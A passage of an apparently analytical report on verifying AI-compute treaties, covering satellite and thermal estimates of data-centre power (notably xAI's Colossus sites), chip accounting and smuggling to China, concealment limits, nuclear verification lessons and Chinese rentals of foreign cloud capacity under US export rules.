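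The substations gave a tighter estimate. In July 2024 the utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image on which it had marked an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. A third substation later appeared, about as large as the second, so an analyst could infer that it would supply another 150 MW. The utility announced the same figure in May 2025. The inference worked because the utility had already labelled a similar substation nearby, which a rival state would be unlikely to do.

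Analysts also have to check that equipment is connected. In September 2025 the third substation looked finished but had no visible link to the building. Workers had removed some chillers by then and were adding large cooling towers, and Epoch AI temporarily cut its estimate from 340 to 268 MW. By February 2026 cables ran from the substation to the building and the towers had replaced all the chillers. An analyst with a single image from the middle of this work could easily have counted cooling that was about to be removed, or missed cooling that was about to start.

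xAI also brought in gas turbines to generate power on site, and here images caught the company exceeding its permission. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) reported 35 turbines, counted in photographs from an aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists describes xAI as having permission for 15 temporary turbines at the time. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* instead describes the turbines as unpermitted until July 2025, when the county approved 15, after its officials had maintained that they needed no permit. On either account, at least 20 turbines had no permit. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

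The turbines also matter to a monitor because a site that generates its own power uses more electricity than the grid's records show. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites could have made the same count. That is important for monitoring a rival state, which wouldn't allow a chartered plane over its data centres.

Colossus 2, built nearby, offers a cleaner test of the cooling method. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there in August 2025 and estimated roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 in September and also estimates 200 MW. A filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first group of chips. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as covering only the servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 MW of IT power.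 The cooling estimate was therefore about 16% too low.

An analyst who counted the chillers correctly but assumed they were cooling H100s would have made a much less accurate estimate. At 1.39 kW per H100, 200 MW supports 144,000 H100s, about half the 278,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives for the first group.

Estimating a site's power from its visible cooling is accurate enough to expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but the cooling that Epoch AI's researchers could see was enough for only 350 MW, as Tom's Hardware reported. The site then grew quickly, and by June Epoch AI estimated 946 MW of IT power from the company's filing, while its separate cooling calculation gave about 850 MW.

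### Thermal images and whether a site is running

A thermal image can show which of a site's equipment is warm and so probably in use. A site that has been idle since it was built can't have trained anything, and one that started running three weeks ago can't have finished a 100-day run.

Colossus is also the best public example of this. The American civil rights organisation NAACP describes thermal images from April 2025 in which nearly all of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. The software developer Simon Willison cites reporting by the Guardian that 33 of them were hot, although the mayor of Memphis had claimed only 15 were in use. The groups behind the images weren't neutral, because they were campaigning against xAI, but they weren't selling thermal data.

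This is good evidence that thermal cameras can tell a running turbine from an idle one. It is weaker evidence that they can do the same for data halls, because turbine exhaust is far hotter than the surrounding air, while a roof or chiller may be only a few degrees warmer. A camera in orbit is also much further away than one on an aircraft.

Most of the public evidence for thermal monitoring from space comes from companies that sell it. One of them, SatVu (2025), released a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and says the image shows which parts of the site are active by the heat of their chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The announcement includes no comparison with metered power and no error rate. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite took the image before its camera failed, and describes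 investors as the audience.

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises investors that they will often see a data centre start up days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu also promises monitoring in any weather, but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

In independent work, journalists supported by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that the Antel data centre in Pando, Uruguay, produces a heat island visible from space. But roofs and paved ground also warm up in the sun, so an area can become hotter after construction whether or not the computers are on. Night images help with this. There has been little public testing of thermal imaging on working data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves it to future research.

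Estimating a site's power use from its heat would be harder still. Sun and wind change the temperature of every surface, and cooling towers carry away much of their heat as water vapour, so a busy tower can look cool. For now, thermal images are most useful for working out when a site started operating, and Epoch AI uses ones taken by drones for this.

### What no outside image shows

A thermal image alone would not distinguish the bitcoin mine at Rockdale from a site that trains AI models, because the mine also has chillers and substations and gives off a great deal of heat. Heavy cooling beside a small hall is a better clue that a site holds AI chips, and photographs taken during construction may also show where the server racks will stand. Even so, an analyst is inferring the presence of AI chips from the building, and their owner could be using them for scientific simulations.

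If the chips run AI, they may be training a new model or serving an existing one to users. The same chips can do both, and Epoch AI counts any site that experiments with, trains or deploys models as an AI data centre, without separating these uses.

Measurements inside the building might separate training from serving, because the two can produce different patterns of power use that software may be able to tell apart. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this classification as too coarse to verify most rules about AI. Developers increasingly use existing models to generate data for training new ones. That work would look like serving on a power meter, although it is a step in training.

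Images also don't show who is using a site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed with SpaceX to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes Anthropic had started using it by 1 June. The next satellite image, from 15 June, shows no major changes since February apart from some solar panels beside the building. Outsiders knew that one of the largest data centres in the world had passed from one AI developer to another only because the companies announced it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Colossus 2 has three users, and images don't show how they divide the chips.

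Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised several of these problems in late 2024. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the images don't easily show the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images can't show chips, but replies that they still provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and allow broad estimates of capacity.

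The evidence from Memphis supports that reply on capacity. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is enough to tell whether a site could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, unless the site is near the boundary. Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for chip type and actual power use. It is strongest for a treaty that limits training runs, since a monitor would need to know how the chips are used as well as how many there are.

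A treaty could avoid part of the problem by limiting sites instead. Baker and colleagues point out that under a cap on the computing capacity a country or company may own, the monitor has to find and measure data centres but doesn't have to know what they are used for. The limits on computing speed that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose suit outside monitoring for the same reason. However, such limits also restrict sites that only serve models or do something harmless.

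### Settling a suspicion

Suppose images reveal an undeclared 100 MW data centre, and its owner says it serves an old chatbot. More photographs are unlikely to show whether that is true. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods a state can use alone reveal the broad shape of another state's investments but are of limited use for learning what it computes. To find out what the data centre is running, the monitor needs access to the site or information from people who know.

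| Method | What it could establish | Does the host have to consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Approximate size, and perhaps whether the site is running | No |
| Espionage | Potentially size, user and purpose | No |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the insider knows | No, but consent makes them safer and better informed |
| Interviews with staff | Purpose, and inconsistencies in the owner's account | Yes |
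| Challenge inspection | Number and type of chips | Yes, usually in advance by treaty |
| Sensors inside the site | Whether declared work accounts for the computing | Yes |

Whistleblowers are a promising source of information because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering insiders anonymous channels, legal protection and money, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties.

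A determined state would try to stop anyone from talking. It could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI automates more research. Baker and colleagues propose requiring relevant employees to visit a building that the monitor controls, with visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who said what. Inside, employees could privately tell the monitor whether their employer's declarations match what they know. This is a good way to protect them from surveillance, but it needs the host's agreement, and a host running a secret site could leave its staff off the list of employees. The monitor would have to search publications and social media for people missing from the list.

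Formal interviews have the same weakness, but they can catch people who never meant to reveal anything, because a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent when its members are questioned separately.

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit the suspect site. Wasil and colleagues take the idea from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules allow inspections at short notice when a member suspects a violation. Inspectors could count the chips, identify their type and compare serial numbers with declared inventories. This would remove the largest errors in the satellite estimate within days. An owner couldn't easily clear out 100,000 chips before the inspectors arrived.

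Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the chips had been doing, because an owner can stop a training run and delete files much faster than it can move hardware. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorised run, and even then the owner might doctor the logs. Inspectors could also stay at a site permanently, as the US-Soviet arms treaty START I allowed at certain facilities.

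The alternative is to leave instruments behind. Baker and colleagues describe power meters and other sensors that would record how many hours the chips were active. The monitor would then compare those hours with the work the owner had declared:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

A site with 100,000 H100s running for 100 days provides 240 million chip-hours. If the owner declares 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of work, that accounts for about 208 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The other 32 million could have gone into a secret run of 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or the owner could have declared all the work and achieved only 35% utilisation.

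The method would therefore catch a hidden 10²⁷ FLOP run easily, but it might miss one of 10²⁵. Devices that sample the data passing between chips could be more precise, and so could rerunning random parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues warn that these methods have unsolved problems and that a host could probably get around them today. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious work.

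Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplements, because a careful violator could evade them. They put more weight on intelligence, insiders and devices attached to the chips. That ranking makes sense if a state is prepared to build underground or underwater, but a monitor would still use satellite images to locate a large building in the open and then ask about it.

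One proposal for handling unclear evidence is for the monitor to ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides, and then investigate the site more intensively. If doubts remained, the monitor could request more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the chips be switched off during the inquiry. A host could refuse any of this, but the treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so that the monitor would not have to prove what was happening inside before other governments responded.

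## Deliberate hiding, and what chip counts reveal

The 10 MW detection floor applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A state training covertly could weaken every signal that a monitor looks for in images and records. But it would still need thousands of chips from a handful of makers, and a monitor can count chips without finding the data centre.

### What hiding changes

A data centre is harder to recognise if it is underground or its cooling and electrical equipment is hidden, because that equipment is its most distinctive feature. The construction work may still be visible, but it could be for almost anything.

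Heat is harder to hide. A state can make the source of the heat harder to recognise, but a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents still has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat.

Grid records are easier to avoid. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of any size could avoid them by generating its own electricity. Policies that encourage data centres to bring their own power may make this look normal. But a private power plant needs fuel and gives off its own heat, as the gas turbines at Colossus showed.

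Paperwork reveals less about a government than about a company, but even a government has little control over the sales records of foreign suppliers.

Intercepted communications would probably reveal little. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but over a network inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect traffic to the outside to be modest. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground ones, but someone has to place the sensors near the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion about a particular location but not search a whole country.

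A hidden project still needs chips, specialised equipment and staff, so suppliers and workers could reveal it. The risk is lower for smaller projects because they buy less and employ fewer people.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They reach this conclusion mostly because so little is known. They have no example of such a site and no estimate of how likely one is, and they say concealment needs more research.

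On a normal schedule, no site in this range could break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. But a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by training for nine months in 8-bit arithmetic, which would break even the loosest of the proposed bans. As recently as September 2024, the largest known data centre, Colossus 1, was that size by Epoch AI's count.

### The record of nuclear inspections

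The best reason for optimism is that states have verified agreements on nuclear weapons, where cheats also had strong reasons to hide what they were doing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties that bar states from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limited the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each type of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, such as developing a banned type of missile, and the monitors detected them all.

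The International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier, weaker inspection system did worse. It concentrated on the facilities that states declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though every programme it missed came to light or ended before producing a weapon. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system greatly. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, inspectors can now investigate suspect sites much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency.

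This record is encouraging but rests on very few cases. If there were three attempts, a system that misses half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The record would also omit any violation that nobody discovered, although a nuclear weapons programme would be hard to keep secret for decades.

The comparison between nuclear and AI verification works best for accounting. States that join a nonproliferation treaty have to declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material. Much of it has civilian uses, as AI chips do. Baker points out that verification in both fields has to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets and withstand well-resourced cheats. Disclosing the addresses of data centres is a smaller concession than those states have made on nuclear sites. Nearly all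 states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable challenges of verifying AI treaties would be ones that states have managed before. But this conclusion applies to checking chips through built-in mechanisms, once engineers have made that secure without exposing the owner's secrets. It doesn't show that inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

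The comparison with nuclear monitoring is much weaker for hidden sites. Work with uranium and plutonium leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can collect, and 300 sensor stations around the world monitor for nuclear tests and sample the air. Training runs leave no such traces. A bomb also needs a roughly fixed amount of material, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a cheat needs a smaller site each year. Baker adds that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI because they have treated it as less urgent than nuclear weapons, though this could change.

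Nuclear history also suggests that a first AI treaty would have one of the weaker verification systems, because all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. Governments closed the worst gap only after Iraq had exploited it. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly when the political will appears. But a training run takes only months, so a cheat could finish one before governments had time to respond.

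### Counting chips

Chip accounting means comparing the number of AI chips made with the number whose owner or location is known. It is useful against concealment because it starts at the factory, and disguising a building doesn't change how many chips Nvidia sold. A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing from the count:

largest hidden cluster ≤ chips made − chips accounted for

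By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that 15.7 million of them had a named owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI thinks the most important of these smaller owners are newer cloud companies, and many of them operate openly. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

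A million chips is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of a real one. To reach it, someone would have to gather every missing chip at one site, which would draw about 1 GW, a hundred times the detection floor. Chip counts limit the total computing capacity anyone could be hiding, and satellite images limit how much of it could be at one site.

The limit is too high to rule out a dangerous run on its own. A million H100-equivalents is about 60% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That many chips could complete 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the threshold in the loosest proposed ban.

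The number is also uncertain, because Koopmanschap and Barten are judging how many of the 4.5 million could be traced by investigators, and nobody has traced them. Even for the 15.7 million, nobody followed individual chips from the factory to their owner. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each customer's spending on equipment.

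The total is uncertain as well. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. A 5% error in the world total would amount to a million H100-equivalents, as many as are supposedly missing. The database also leaves out smaller chip makers and doesn't subtract retired chips. An inspectorate with the makers' own delivery records and serial numbers could estimate the total much more accurately.

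Even if nobody cheated, a monitor with a perfect sales record would find more chips sold than running, because chips take time to deliver and install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a delay of three months and estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The other four million were on their way to data centres or waiting to be installed.

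The stock has grown quickly since then. Chip makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continued through 2026, the stock would have reached about 42 million by the end of September and would pass 50 million by the end of the year. At least one reported figure fits this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025.

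If 5% of the stock is still unaccounted for at the end of 2026, the maximum size of a hidden cluster will have risen from one million to more than 2.5 million. The count has to become more accurate each year to keep that maximum from rising.

### A known owner is not a known location

A monitor who knows who bought a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track which countries chips are in, and companies often build data centres abroad. It also doesn't track who uses the chips, so those that OpenAI or Anthropic rent count as the cloud provider's. By the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used, 78% of the world's computing capacity had a named owner, but Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15%. The located share has since risen to 46%.

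Customs records can narrow the search to a country, but they don't identify the building. Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, about 50,000, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, enough to fill a site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. A count based on ownership alone would have treated all 136,000 as accounted for.

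Even Megaspeed's ownership is unclear. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners who may have ties to China. This doesn't prove that the missing chips went there.

Chips can also wait for months between seller and user. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Export licences don't show where chips are either. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the US government approved these chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but that its records list them as not shipped.

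One remedy is to check the location of each chip after its sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes a comparison of five kinds of location checks by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Only physical inspections and timed signals met the researchers' requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. With timed signals, a trusted server contacts the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

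The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check. But a chip in a hidden site could stop responding to timed signals. The monitor would then know which chip was missing and whom to ask about it, but not where it had gone.

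### What smugglers have managed

Chip smuggling into China is the best real-world test of how many chips can be hidden. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

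The estimate combines two calculations. The first counts chips that left the legitimate supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted or that went missing. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to 530,000 to allow for undetected smuggling.

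The second calculation starts with the grey market inside China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adding an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and gives a total of 700,000 chips.

The first result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have noticed, and there is little direct evidence of that share. Epoch AI uses a central value of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged to have been smuggled really were, and investigators had noticed 80% of the smuggling, the true total would be about 350,000. If they had noticed 10%, it would be 2.8 million.

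Just two cases also make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. One is Megaspeed, and in the other, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. If either case turns out to be exaggerated, the figure from the first calculation will fall sharply.

Combining the two calculations produces a narrower interval than either has alone. The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval, because the calculations rely partly on the same cases and so their errors are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. The similar result is only modest support, because both estimates are partly based on the same model by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

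Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. If that many passed through one country, a total of several hundred thousand is believable.

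The table shows what these quantities of chips could train if someone gathered them in one place, assuming the usual 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Group of chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Unaccounted for worldwide, by Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
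| Smuggled to China, central estimate | 660,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Smuggled to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Missing from Megaspeed's sites | 111,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and several of the larger reported deals involved a few thousand. A government that wanted to gather these chips would have to get them from many owners, any of whom might reveal the effort.

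The smuggling record is an imperfect guide to cheating on a treaty. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so smugglers had to evade only foreign authorities. If China signed a treaty, its own police would be obliged to look for smugglers too. On the other hand, a government that decided to cheat would have far more resources than any smuggler.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others, and favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. A data centre can stand almost anywhere and look like something else, but an advanced chip has to pass through one of a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging used in frontier AI chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the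 Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from production to a monitored data centre, and treaty members could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

This approach also remains more effective than satellite imagery as sites shrink. A satellite can't recognise a site with 100 chips, but a monitor could have counted those chips at the factory. If every new chip is tracked, a monitor has to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins.

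The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses this argument to answer the objection that China or another signatory would cheat. It accepts that some chips would escape monitoring, and one of its researchers guesses the total at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, which should fall as chips wear out. The institute's draft treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, so a covert project would be short of expertise as well as chips. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of their AI infrastructure. If the first checks proved too weak, the institute expects that governments that fear extinction would accept more intrusive ones.

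That guess fits badly with the draft's own limit, which would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run 35 times that size in 100 days. A cheater with 500,000 could reach 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. The institute's reply therefore depends heavily on deterrence and on controlling research. The institute has not yet settled which research to restrict or how to verify that this research has stopped, and it concedes that verification would become harder if AI systems did much of the research.

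Existing chips are the biggest gap in the plan. A single search at the start is manageable only if there are few chips to find, and the world's stock probably more than doubled in 2026. A state that expects a treaty also has a reason to set chips aside before signing it, and no rule requires anyone to record where chips go. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold 0.2% of a stock of 50 million, which is far smaller than the margin of error in any current estimate.

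Chips made in China avoid some of the foreign bottlenecks. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. That was only 3% of the total, but it would be enough to fill a 100,000-chip site in three months. Foreign inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories to count the finished chips and make sure that rejected ones didn't leave by another route. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement. They do think that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. For now, unreported production at a declared factory is the more realistic danger.

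## Rented cloud capacity in many regions

A developer can avoid building a data centre or buying hardware by renting chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its chips over the internet. The data centre may already be in Epoch AI's database, with its permits in order and a known owner for every chip inside. But satellite images can't show which developer is renting the chips or what it is running on them.

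Renting also removes the warning time that construction gives, because a tenant can start training as soon as a provider has enough free chips. Chip accounting doesn't help, because it lists rented chips under the provider's name. But renting creates contracts, invoices and usage logs, and getting those records is a monitor's best chance of catching a covert tenant.

### Who knows what in the rental chain

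Several companies can stand between the maker of a chip and the people training a model on it, and each sees only part of the arrangement.

| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which company bought the chips | Who rents them |
| Owner of the building | How much power the tenant draws | Who uses the chips remotely |
| Cloud provider | The customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use | Who owns the customer, and what the work is for |
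| Reseller | The name of the next customer | What the work is for |
| End user | Everything | |

The cloud provider has the most useful records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers already collect about their customers, including billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Providers also record the hardware a customer reserves, the energy it uses and the traffic in and out, and some measure how busy each chip is. They don't collect the customer's code or data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

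Outsiders can still learn very little from the name on a contract. Nscale, a British cloud provider, gave a Singapore company called Spring access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway. Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale's filings for an American share listing didn't mention ByteDance directly (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). A supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Nscale may well have known who owned Spring, but an investor or foreign government reading the filings would have had to work out the connection.

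### Documented rentals

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several other cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

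EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes later contracts, at different stages of completion, with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. In one, Tencent plans to lease capacity in Indonesia with about 6,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip.

The table converts these deals into H100-equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s and assuming that a GB300 is at least as fast.

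| Tenant and location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Tencent, Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 GB300 | at least 15,000 | at least 5 × 10²⁵ |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 5,750 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance, Norway | over 2,000 B200 | over 5,000 | over 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

INF Tech rented enough chips to repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 100 days, which would break a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Tan cites an argument that the rental was too small to matter, because training a new frontier model would take orders of magnitude more chips. That is about right for the largest models of 2026, but a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would also cover smaller ones. Tencent's Japanese contract could provide enough compute to break a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP.

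These cases became public through news reports and company filings, and the tenants had little legal reason to hide them. They show that a foreign company can easily rent enough chips for a large run, but not how often anyone rents chips secretly.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the industry knows how much US cloud compute China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, and thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range.

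King calculates the upper bound by subtraction, starting from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the capacity that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and sorting through smaller owners reduces this to 9 million. Chinese companies could reach 9 million only by renting every available chip. The lower bound comes from press reports of rentals.

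ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigns a range of possible sizes to each known project, allows for undiscovered rentals, and combines the ranges in a simulation. The most important known project is a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

The two estimates are close partly because both depend on public reports of the same kind of deal. ChinaTalk's range starts below King's lower bound, so even the minimum is uncertain. Neither estimate counts American-owned chips separately. ChinaTalk's figure includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves, as well as capacity from European and Asian providers. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese customers, none would answer.

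If the median is right, Chinese companies get more computing capacity through remote access than from all the AI chips China has made. ChinaTalk puts the total for Chinese-made chips at about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The rented chips are spread over many sites and serve many tenants.

Long-distance signal delay is a poor reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk cites it. The chips that have to exchange data quickly are in the same building, and it makes little difference if an engineer's commands take a fraction of a second to arrive from Shanghai. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way already. Distance becomes a serious problem only when one run uses chips at several sites. China's restrictions on exporting its citizens' data are a more plausible obstacle, as a reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested.

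### What American rules allowed, and what changed in November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but did not cover remote use of those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the US Commerce Department, had concluded in January 2009 that they did not apply to selling computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tan noted in May 2026 that renting was lawful even when the chips were in the United States.

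A new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant, according to BIS (2026), to prevent circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Its main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of those places.

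A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s

750 H100s can complete a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. They need less than 1 MW, so a site of that size would be far too small for satellites to detect. The rule will expose much smaller amounts of computing than satellites can, if providers follow it.

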